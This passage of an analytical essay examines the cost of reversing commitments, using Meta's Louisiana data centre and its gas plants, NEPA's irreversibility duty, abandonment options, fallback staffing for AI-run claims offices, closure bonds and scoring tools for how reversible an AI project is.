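Entergy's pipeline contract provides a rough check on the assumptions about fuel use. Emissions from burning all the gas the company has reserved capacity for would total about 97 million tonnes over 20 years. That is enough gas to run the two approved plants near the data centre at full output, so the assumptions are plausible.

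Half of the committed emissions would come after Meta's 15-year contract ends. This forecast assumes that nobody intervenes, and regulators could still prevent those later emissions by closing the plants. The carbon dioxide already in the air by then would be much closer to a residual loss. Somebody could in principle pay to remove it, but at an illustrative price of $200 a tonne, removing 460 million tonnes would cost $92 billion, almost six times the cost of building the plants.

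The figures leave out methane that leaks from wells and pipelines. They also don't show how much the plants would add to total emissions, because on some days the new plants may replace older ones that burn more gas for the same electricity. Meta says it will add enough clean energy to the grid to match the data centre's use. The original settlement allows for 1,500 MW of solar power, and Entergy says Meta will help fund up to 2,500 MW of new renewable capacity under the 2026 agreement. If all 4,000 MW were solar and ran at a quarter of maximum output on average, it would supply a fifth of the full campus's demand.

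The seven new plants will also be able to use carbon capture or burn some hydrogen later. This makes it easier to reduce their emissions without closing them, but somebody would still have to pay for the equipment or the hydrogen.

### The price of closing a plant early

Committed emissions show how much a plant might emit, but not how hard it would be to stop. Peter Erickson and colleagues addressed this in *Assessing Carbon Lock-In* (2015), which compares investments by three main measures:

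- how long the equipment lasts
- how far its emissions would exceed what is compatible with limiting global warming to 2°C
- how high a carbon price would have to be before replacing it early made financial sense

They found that, worldwide, lock-in was greatest for coal plants, gas plants and oil-powered vehicles.

Building a gas plant raises the carbon price needed to make a clean alternative competitive, because the alternative then has to compete with the cost of running the plant rather than the full cost of building and running it.

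Suppose gas costs $4 per million Btu, so running one of the seven new plants costs about $30 per megawatt-hour, including maintenance. Recovering the construction cost over 30 years at an 8% return adds about $37, for a total of $67. Suppose also that clean electricity available around the clock costs $80 per megawatt-hour, and that the gas plant emits 0.35 tonnes of CO2 per megawatt-hour. Before construction, a carbon price above about $37 a tonne would make clean power cheaper ((80 − 67) ÷ 0.35). Once the plant is built, the construction money is already spent, so the carbon price would have to exceed about $143 ((80 − 30) ÷ 0.35). Building the plant would therefore nearly quadruple the carbon price needed to make clean power cheaper, with the same technology and fuel.

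The plants would rank high on all three measures. They last for decades and emit millions of tonnes a year, and replacing them early would require a high carbon price. An AI chip, by contrast, lasts only a few years, and its owner can run it on any source of electricity.

This calculation assumes that someone still needs the electricity. If the data centre closed and nobody else wanted its electricity, Entergy could shut a plant without replacing it, and the relevant carbon price would be much lower. But new gas plants use less fuel than old ones, so Entergy might keep the new plants running and close older ones. Emissions would then fall by less than the data centre's size might suggest.

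### Parts with different lives

An AI data centre combines equipment that wears out at very different rates.

| Part | Expected life | Who else could use it |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips and servers | 5.5 years in Meta's accounts | Other AI companies, which could move them elsewhere |
| Building and cooling system | Decades | Another computing company willing to use the site |
| Substations and power lines | Decades | The wider region for long-distance lines, but only the site's next occupant for substations on it |
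| Gas plants | 30 years | All Entergy Louisiana customers, if they need the power |

An asset's abandonment value is what its owner could still get for it on leaving. This depends on how many other buyers could use the asset and whether they want it when the owner leaves. Chips are easy to move but lose value as better ones appear. The building stays useful for longer, but there is little other demand in the rural area for an enormous hall full of cooling equipment.

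The first three plants could plausibly still be useful if Meta left. When Entergy applied to build them, its long-term plan already included four other gas plants, due to open between 2041 and 2044. If Meta left after 15 years, Entergy could use the three plants in place of some of those, so it would have built capacity early that it already planned to add.

This works less well for ten plants, since they would have far more capacity than the four in that plan. Entergy could look for another data centre to supply, but Meta would be hard to replace. Singerman reports that the 173 data centres planned in the south-eastern US would add 9,600 MW of demand over the next five to six years. Hyperion's 5,000 MW is more than half of that.

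Transmission costs are split in a similar way. Meta's side pays for the substations on its own land and the lines that connect them to the grid. All of Entergy's customers will pay for the other transmission the project needs, which costs more than half a billion dollars, according to Earthjustice. Entergy might later use a long line to carry power to other towns, but it would have little use for the six substations if the data centre were empty.

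### Stranded or scarce?

Meta's capital spending was about $72 billion in 2025, and in January 2026 the company forecast $115–135 billion for the year. It sold $30 billion of bonds in October 2025, which roughly doubled its debt, according to a Wall Street Journal article attached to Earthjustice's motion. The Hyperion joint venture borrowed another $27 billion. Meta's market value fell by about $300 billion within days after its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, warned that spending on AI would rise further.

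Companies and investors disagree about how quickly AI chips lose their value. Meta extended the expected life of its servers to 5.5 years at the start of 2025, while Amazon shortened the life of some of its own from six years to five, citing the pace of AI development. In November 2025, the investor Michael Burry argued that two or three years was more realistic, and that large technology companies would understate their depreciation by $176 billion between 2026 and 2028. Spreading the cost of $10 billion of chips over three years instead of 5.5 raises the annual expense from $1.8 billion to $3.3 billion.

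Rental prices suggested that chips have longer useful lives. In November 2025 CoreWeave, which rents out AI computers, said a customer had renewed a large contract for Nvidia's H100 chips, introduced in 2022, at a price within 5% of the original. However, CoreWeave has an interest in persuading lenders that old chips keep their value, and one renewal during a shortage is weak evidence of what prices would be in a glut.

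IEEFA, a research institute critical of the project, warns in *Entergy's data center-driven natural gas buildout will cost Louisiana residents* (2026) that Entergy's customers will be liable for stranded plants if demand for AI falls short of Meta's expectations. It also expects the plants to raise electricity bills by making the region more dependent on gas. Cathy Kunkel, who wrote the underlying report, was also the expert witness behind Earthjustice's motion, so the two documents do not independently support each other.

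Those who expect scarcity can point to demand forecasts. Singerman reports that 451 Research, part of S&P Global, expects the power supplied to US data centres to rise from 64,400 MW in 2025 to 183,000 MW in 2030. If that forecast is right, another company might want to take over a site that already has a grid connection and a power supply. Zuckerberg told investors in October 2025 that, at worst, Meta would have built a couple of years too early and would grow into the extra capacity.

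A forecast for 2030, however, is weak evidence of whether anyone will need the plants in 2045. Even on Meta's estimate of how long chips last, a plant with a 30-year life will outlast about five generations of them. Each time the chips wear out, Meta can install the replacements in Louisiana or somewhere else. Zuckerberg's reassurance also applies better to Meta than to Entergy's customers, because Meta can shift work to its other data centres, while the customers cannot move a power plant.

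The public has little information with which to judge the risk. Meta is not a party to the case before the regulators, so opponents could not formally question it. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Meta Hides Data Center Info As it Pushes More Risks* reports that opponents obtained a subpoena requiring Meta to substantiate its investment, permanent jobs and electricity demand, and that a judge upheld it in August 2026 but the regulators then cancelled it. The regulators will therefore vote on the seven plants without that evidence from Meta, which knows best how long it expects to need them.

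### Losing a data centre without losing AI

Power plants and AI deployments are hard to reverse for different reasons. Engineers can shut down a gas plant within hours, and the money spent building it is a sunk cost. But there is pressure to keep it running because its running costs are low and customers object to paying for an idle plant. The insurance office spent little on equipment but lacks the staff to do without its AI system.

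The methods from climate research therefore apply only partly to AI deployment. Anyone planning a deployment can separate its parts by how long they last and ask who could reuse each one. Committed emissions are easy to calculate because engineers know a plant's capacity and how much gas it burns, but nobody has comparable figures for how fast claims handlers lose and relearn their skills.

A data centre can also become stranded while people still rely on AI. If new chips did the same work with half the electricity, Meta might abandon Hyperion while its AI business kept growing. An insurance office that used Meta's models would probably notice nothing, because Meta would run them in another data centre. If the office instead went back to human claims handlers, the gas plants would run as before, since no single customer uses enough AI to affect them.

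Overbuilding could even increase dependence on AI. Once investors have written off the cost of a data centre, its owner can make money by selling computing at any price above its running cost. AI would become cheaper, and more organisations would hand work to it. As in Lambiotte's model, their reliance could outlast the low prices. When the chips wore out and prices rose again, organisations that had let their staff go would have to pay the higher price.

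## Putting reversal cost into assessments and investment decisions

US federal agencies have had to report the irreversible parts of their major projects since 1970. This duty comes from environmental law, but its history shows what can happen when a government requires assessments to cover reversibility. Investors instead put a price on the right to stop. Regulators of mines and nuclear plants go further and make operators guarantee the money for closing the sites. Organisations can adapt all three methods to AI, although money alone will not replace staff who have left or forgotten how to do the work.

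### A duty to report what cannot be undone

The National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) requires a federal agency to write a detailed statement before it takes a major action that would significantly affect the environment. The current text, U.S. Congress' *National Environmental Policy Act of 1969* (2025), requires the statement to include "any irreversible and irretrievable commitments of Federal resources." The original wording, preserved in the notes to the U.S. Code, covered "resources" of any kind. Congress added "Federal" in 2023, so on a literal reading the clause no longer covers permanent losses to a project's neighbours.

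The Act does not explain what counts as irreversible. In *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, Sunstein (2008) points out that every loss is irreversible in a sense, since even an afternoon spent playing tennis never comes back. He identifies two more useful meanings. The first is economic, and holds that it can be worth paying to keep options open when the future is uncertain. The second covers losses that differ in kind from anything that might replace them, such as the extinction of a species. The first is closer to reversal cost and the second to residual loss. An assessment needs both, because a price measures the first much better than the second.

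### When the review is due

The federal appeals court in Washington faced the Collingridge dilemma in the D.C. Circuit's *Scientists' Institute for Public Information, Inc. v. Atomic Energy Commission* (1973), seven years before Collingridge described it. The Commission was developing a new type of nuclear reactor, the fast breeder, and argued that it was too early to assess the whole programme. The court disagreed. It told agencies to weigh four questions when deciding whether a review is due:

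- How likely is the technology to become commercially feasible, and how soon?
- How much does the agency already know about its effects and the alternatives?
- How far is the programme committing resources for good and closing off options?
- How severe will the effects be if the technology succeeds?

The judges were worried that money spent on developing a technology creates pressure to use it. A year earlier, the D.C. Circuit (1972) had observed that each additional sum invested in a project tilts the decision away from environmental concerns. But Congress resisted this pressure in 1983, after the government had spent more than a billion dollars on the breeder demonstration plant. It stopped funding the plant, largely because of rising costs and fears about the spread of plutonium.

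A later case, *Sierra Club v. Peterson* (D.C. Circuit, 1983), gave a more precise rule. The US Forest Service wanted to lease land in Idaho and Wyoming for oil and gas exploration and study the effects after companies had submitted drilling plans. On about 28,000 acres, the leases let the government impose conditions on drilling but not refuse it. The court held that signing those leases committed the government, so the full review had to come first. The government could postpone the review only if it kept the power to refuse all drilling in the meantime.

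This rule would work well for AI. The claims office commits itself when it lets thirty of its forty handlers go, which may be months after it switches the system on. It could do a light review while all forty are still employed, and complete a full one before the first redundancy. The due dates for Canada's questionnaire, by contrast, may be unrelated to when the staff leave.

### Whether the duty changed decisions

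NEPA can require an agency to report an irreversible commitment but cannot stop the agency from making it. In May 2025 the Supreme Court ruled 8–0 in favor of a planned 88-mile railway in Utah and called NEPA a "purely procedural statute," according to Greenberg Traurig's *Landmark Supreme Court Decision Limits NEPA Review Scope*. The Court has never ruled for a challenger under the Act, according to the Cato Institute's *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County*.

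Full statements are also rare. NEPA applies to more than 100,000 federal actions a year, but historically 1% or less have led to a full statement, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Judicial Review and the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA)* (2025). At least 95% fall into categories that agencies have decided in advance do not normally have significant effects.

The statements agencies do write can change projects. Stava, Thogmartin and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying the substantive influence of public comment*, examined 108 of them and found that public comments led to substantive changes in 62% of cases. In 45 cases the agency changed its plans for reducing harm and credited the comments. The study relies on the agencies' own explanations and did not separate the irreversibility clause from the rest of the statement. Nobody seems to know whether that clause has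 ever changed a decision by itself. *Effectiveness in NEPA decision making* finds only limited understanding even of what the Act as a whole has achieved in 50 years.

The Council on Environmental Quality's *NEPA Effectiveness Study* reports that some agencies treat the environmental impact statement as an end in itself. But writing the statements may have changed agencies indirectly. Legal Planet's *Can NEPA change agency decisionmaking?* (2025) describes how environmental review can bring in scientists who care about fish, for example, and who then take part in the agency's internal decisions. One scholar found this effect at the Army Corps of Engineers and the Forest Service. A duty to estimate reversal cost might work the same way if it led a company to keep someone who knows how people did the work before AI.

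### What the right to stop is worth

The right to abandon a project has value even if nobody uses it, because it limits the loss if things go badly. NYU Stern's *Valuing an Option to Abandon* gives the example of Disney considering a $250 million investment in holiday properties. The expected income is worth $254 million today, so the expected profit is only $4 million. But Disney's partner has agreed to buy Disney's share for $150 million at any time in the next five years.

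Finance specialists price such a right as a put option, which is a right to sell something at a fixed price. Suppose the interest rate is 7% and the 25-year project loses a twenty-fifth of its value each year. With the source's measure of income uncertainty, the standard option formula gives the right to leave a value of about $7.9 million, almost twice the expected profit from staying.

An organisation using AI rarely has a partner who has promised to buy it out. *Investor Valuation of the Abandonment Option* (Berger, Ofek and Swary, 1995) explains that, in theory, the right to abandon is worth more when assets are general-purpose. The claims office could sell its laptops, but nobody would pay much for prompts written for its own policies. The value of its right to stop comes mainly from the losses it could avoid, and the office can increase that value by making withdrawal cheaper.

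### Pricing a fallback

Suppose withdrawing from AI would cost the claims office $6 million. For $200,000 a year, the office could employ five more handlers at $40,000 each to decide claims without AI and be ready to train others. Withdrawal would then cost only $1 million.

The fallback costs $200,000 a year and saves $5 million only if the office withdraws, so it pays for itself when the yearly chance of withdrawal exceeds 4%. At a 1% chance, it would save $50,000 a year on average. At 10%, it would save $500,000. Managers may find it easier to judge the chance over a whole contract. A 4% yearly chance is equivalent to about 18% over five years.

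This calculation covers withdrawal from AI, so the chance of switching suppliers, such as the 11% a year in the Menlo Ventures survey, is the wrong probability to use. That figure would help the office decide whether to keep a second model ready, but not whether to keep five handlers.

The answer changes if withdrawal becomes more expensive as former staff forget the work or retire. The table assumes that the cost of withdrawal rises by 10% a year without a fallback, but that regular practice keeps it at $1 million with a fallback.

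| Year | Cost of withdrawal without a fallback | Saving from the fallback | Yearly chance at which it pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $6.0 million | $5.0 million | 4.0% |
| 3 | $7.3 million | $6.3 million | 3.2% |
| 5 | $8.8 million | $7.8 million | 2.6% |
| 10 | $14.1 million | $13.1 million | 1.5% |

An office that considered only the first year would reject the fallback at a 3% chance of withdrawal. But over the full ten years, ignoring interest, the fallback is worth its cost if that chance is above about 2.4%. The office also cannot safely wait until year five to buy it, because the people it needs may have left by then.

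The fallback is worth much less if the five handlers spend their days approving the AI system's decisions and lose their own skill. Withdrawal might then cost $4 million even with them, so the fallback would save only $2 million and be worth paying for only if the chance of withdrawal were above 10%.

The simple threshold also leaves out two reasons to keep a fallback. First, a $6 million bill might bankrupt the office, in which case it should pay more than the average saving to avoid one. Second, the office will withdraw more often if withdrawing is cheaper. Suppose the AI system starts to make mistakes that will cost $2.5 million over the next few years. The office will withdraw if that costs $1 million, saving $1.5 million, but will put up with the mistakes if withdrawing costs $6 million.

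### Making someone guarantee the exit

A company may calculate its reversal cost correctly and still be unable to pay it. US nuclear operators therefore have to arrange funding for a plant's dismantling while the plant is still earning money. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission sets a minimum amount and requires operators to report on their funds at least every two years. Many operators save the money in a trust reserved for dismantling. The minimum covers removing radioactivity, but not storing spent fuel or demolishing clean buildings.

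Under the Surface Mining Control and Reclamation Act of 1977, a US coal company must post a bond before it starts digging. If the company fails to restore the land, the regulator can use the bond to pay for the restoration. The regulator releases the bond in stages and holds part of it until new vegetation has survived for at least five years, or ten in dry areas. Releasing the bond in stages is a good model for any reversal whose success is hard to judge when the work ends.

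A guarantee is weak if it depends on the company whose failure to pay it is meant to cover. Some states let large coal companies "self-bond," or promise to pay without outside backing. Alpha Natural Resources, Arch Coal and Peabody Energy all went bankrupt in 2015 or 2016 with such promises outstanding. Entergy's customers in Louisiana face a similar risk because their protection depends partly on Meta's capped guarantee.

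With AI, funds and bonds would work best for output reversal. A company that used AI to decide insurance claims could post a bond to pay for reviewing refusals and correcting the wrong ones if the company failed. Money is less useful for withdrawal, because it cannot quickly replace claims handlers if insurers have all stopped training them. A regulator worried about withdrawal could instead require the company to show each year that it can run part of the service without AI.

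### Rights to leave a supplier

Governments have done more to make it easier to switch suppliers. The EU's Data Act, which has applied since September 2025, gives customers of cloud and similar online services the right to move elsewhere. Suppliers cannot require more than two months' notice. After that, the supplier normally has 30 days to complete the move, or up to seven months if it shows that 30 days is not technically feasible. From 12 January 2027, the Act bans switching charges.

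A hosted AI model will often count as such a service, but the right to switch does not cover the model itself, which is the supplier's property. The claims office could take its data and the prompts it had written, but it would still have to test those prompts on another model.

At a Dublin conference reported in the Law Society of Ireland's *Resist AI ‘accidental lock-in’ warning to firms* (2026), Rob Owens of Ireland's central bank asked whether a customer changing platforms would move its agents to the new one or rebuild them from scratch. Tiernan O Moráin, of the drinks company Diageo, warned that pressure to deliver AI quickly can cause "accidental lock-in," and advised companies to agree exit terms at the outset.

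In April 2025 the White House's Office of Management and Budget told federal agencies to protect themselves against vendor lock-in when buying AI, with contract terms on matters such as knowledge transfer, clear pricing and the portability of data and models. The instructions exclude national security systems, so they would not have covered Claude on the Pentagon's classified networks, where lock-in caused the most trouble.

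Like the exit plans that banks must write, these rules help with a supplier switch but not with withdrawal from AI.

### Scores and evidence

Ivey Business School's *Governance Readiness Diagnostic* gives reversibility much more weight than Canada's questionnaire does. Managers rate each AI project from 0 to 1 on reversibility (*R*), stewardship (*S*) and criticality (*C*). Stewardship means that a named person is responsible for the system's outputs and able to challenge them, while criticality means how much damage a failure could do. The score is

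*R* + *S* + (1 − *C*).

A project is red and should pause if it scores below 1 or if *R* and *S* are both 0.4 or lower. It is green if it scores at least 2 and *R* and *S* are both at least 0.6. All other projects are yellow and need more safeguards before they expand. The ratings below are illustrative.

| Project | *R* | *S* | *C* | Score | Zone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries of internal meetings | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 2.5 | Green |
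| Claims system, all forty handlers kept | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 1.7 | Yellow |
| Claims system, ten handlers and an excellent manager | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 1.2 | Yellow |
| No way to recover, highest stakes, perfect manager | 0.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | Yellow |

The minimum of 0.6 prevents a hard-to-reverse project from getting a green rating. But a good manager can still keep such a project from being rated red, even if a failure would be as damaging as possible and nobody could recover from it. A simple correction would be to rate any project red if *R* is low and *C* is high.

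The diagnostic also uses a narrower idea of reversibility. According to Ivey Business School's *In the AI race, the best brakes win* (2026), the diagnostic's designer, management professor Hubert Pun, measures how long it takes to return a system to a safe state after someone identifies a problem. He compares this with a "survival window," the time before the failure becomes irreversible, which might be milliseconds for a live chatbot or weeks for a strategic report. This comparison is useful for outputs if managers add the time it takes to notice the problem. The claims office might have been able to stop its system within an hour, but it took two years to discover the wrong refusals. An office that returned to safety by switching to another model could also score well even if it could not stop using AI.

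*Who Can Change Course?* (Tran, 2026), a review of 72 works on who controls AI, takes a different approach that doesn't use a score. It uses the term "retained option value" for the practical scope to change course after committing resources. The options include changing supplier, going back to a simpler process, and ending the AI system while keeping the service going. Tran counts an alternative as feasible only for a specific decision, with a stated standard of service, budget and deadline. A tested migration, a funded continuity plan and retained experts are good evidence that an alternative is feasible, while a list of other suppliers or a contractual right to leave is weaker evidence.

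Tran also distinguishes the means to change course from the authority to do so, using two imaginary hospitals. In one, a committee can suspend an AI system, but the hospital has no safe way to manage without it. In the other, switching systems would be easy, but nobody has to consider complaints about the current one. Both could get the same low score on a single measure of reversibility, although the first hospital needs a fallback and the second needs a procedure for considering complaints.

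Tran's criteria are better suited to a single important decision, while Ivey's score is better suited to sorting dozens of projects quickly. But Tran's review does not test whether organisations that meet its criteria change course more easily, and the descriptions of Ivey's tool give no evidence that its zones predict which projects will go wrong.

### Bad forecasts and box-ticking

Reversal cost is hard to forecast, and the breeder reactor shows how badly forecasts can fail. The Commission expected utilities to build 49 breeder plants in the 1980s, 453 in the 1990s and 733 in the following decade, but they built none. Yet when the Commission called an environmental forecast "crystal ball inquiry," the court sensibly replied that the Commission had trusted its projections enough to use them when asking Congress for money, so it could also use them to estimate environmental effects. Likewise,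 an office that justifies an AI system by the wages it will save has already estimated how many people it would have to bring back to reverse the decision.

A rough estimate is often enough. Masinter (2020), in *The National Environmental Policy Act*, proposes that agencies decide how much to study by comparing the cost of more information with its expected benefit. Suppose the claims office knows only that its fallback would save between $3 million and $8 million if the AI were withdrawn. The yearly chance of withdrawal at which the fallback becomes worth buying is then somewhere between 2.5% and 6.7%. If managers put that chance at about 10%, they can buy the fallback without further study. If they put it at 4%, a better estimate of the savings is worth paying for, and a week of processing claims without AI might provide one.

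Managers who want a project approved also have a reason to rate it as easy to reverse. A test is harder to fake than a rating, although a manager can still schedule the test for a quiet week and use the best staff. Tran argues that neither the supplier nor the project's sponsor should be the only judge. An outside insurer that issued a bond would have a stronger reason to be accurate, because it would lose money if it underestimated the cost of reversal.

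### Costs that fall on other people

A fallback costs money even if nobody needs it, and a company that keeps one may lose business to a cheaper rival that doesn't. For a system with a 1% chance of withdrawal and the costs in the example, the company should not keep a fallback. Reversibility criteria are useful partly because they help companies identify the many projects that don't need one.

An office that counts only its own costs may also reject a fallback that would benefit society. Suppose a slow withdrawal would cost claimants another $5 million in unpaid repairs and missed rent, and the fallback would prevent this. Based on its own costs, the office needs a 4% chance of withdrawal to justify the fallback. If it includes the claimants' losses, the threshold falls to $0.2 million ÷ $10 million, or 2%. At a 3% chance, the fallback is worth its cost overall, but the office would save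 money by going without it and leaving claimants exposed.

Better accounting inside the company will not fix this, because the company does not pay those costs. A regulator could make it pay by requiring compensation or a bond, or could require every insurer to keep a fallback. Requiring a fallback would also remove the advantage a rival gains by not having one. Some of the harm cannot sensibly be priced, so an assessment should describe it separately instead of adding it to the $6 million. In the Robodebt case, for example, the judge considered the compensation victims received for psychiatric illness inadequate.

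### Irreversible choices worth making

Some decisions are good partly because nobody can reverse them. Health workers eradicated smallpox so that it would not return. Users of an open-weight model benefit because the developer cannot take it back. A company may also be right to close its old process, because staff who can always return to it may never learn the new one.

Giving up even the right to stop can be worthwhile if the discount is large enough. If a supplier offers the claims office a discount of $0.3 million a year for a contract it cannot leave early, and the right to leave is worth $0.2 million a year, the office should accept. A criterion that simply penalised irreversible choices would lead it to reject the contract. NEPA avoids this problem by requiring agencies to report irreversible commitments without forbidding them. An organisation could do the same by asking a more senior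 person to approve them.

Refusing to deploy AI can also cause permanent losses. If detection software finds adenomas that doctors would miss, a hospital that waits a year for a better exit plan may leave some patients with cancers it could have prevented. Since 2023 NEPA has required agencies to analyse the environmental harm of not going ahead, as well as the harm of the project. An assessment of an AI system could likewise estimate what people would permanently lose with and without deployment.
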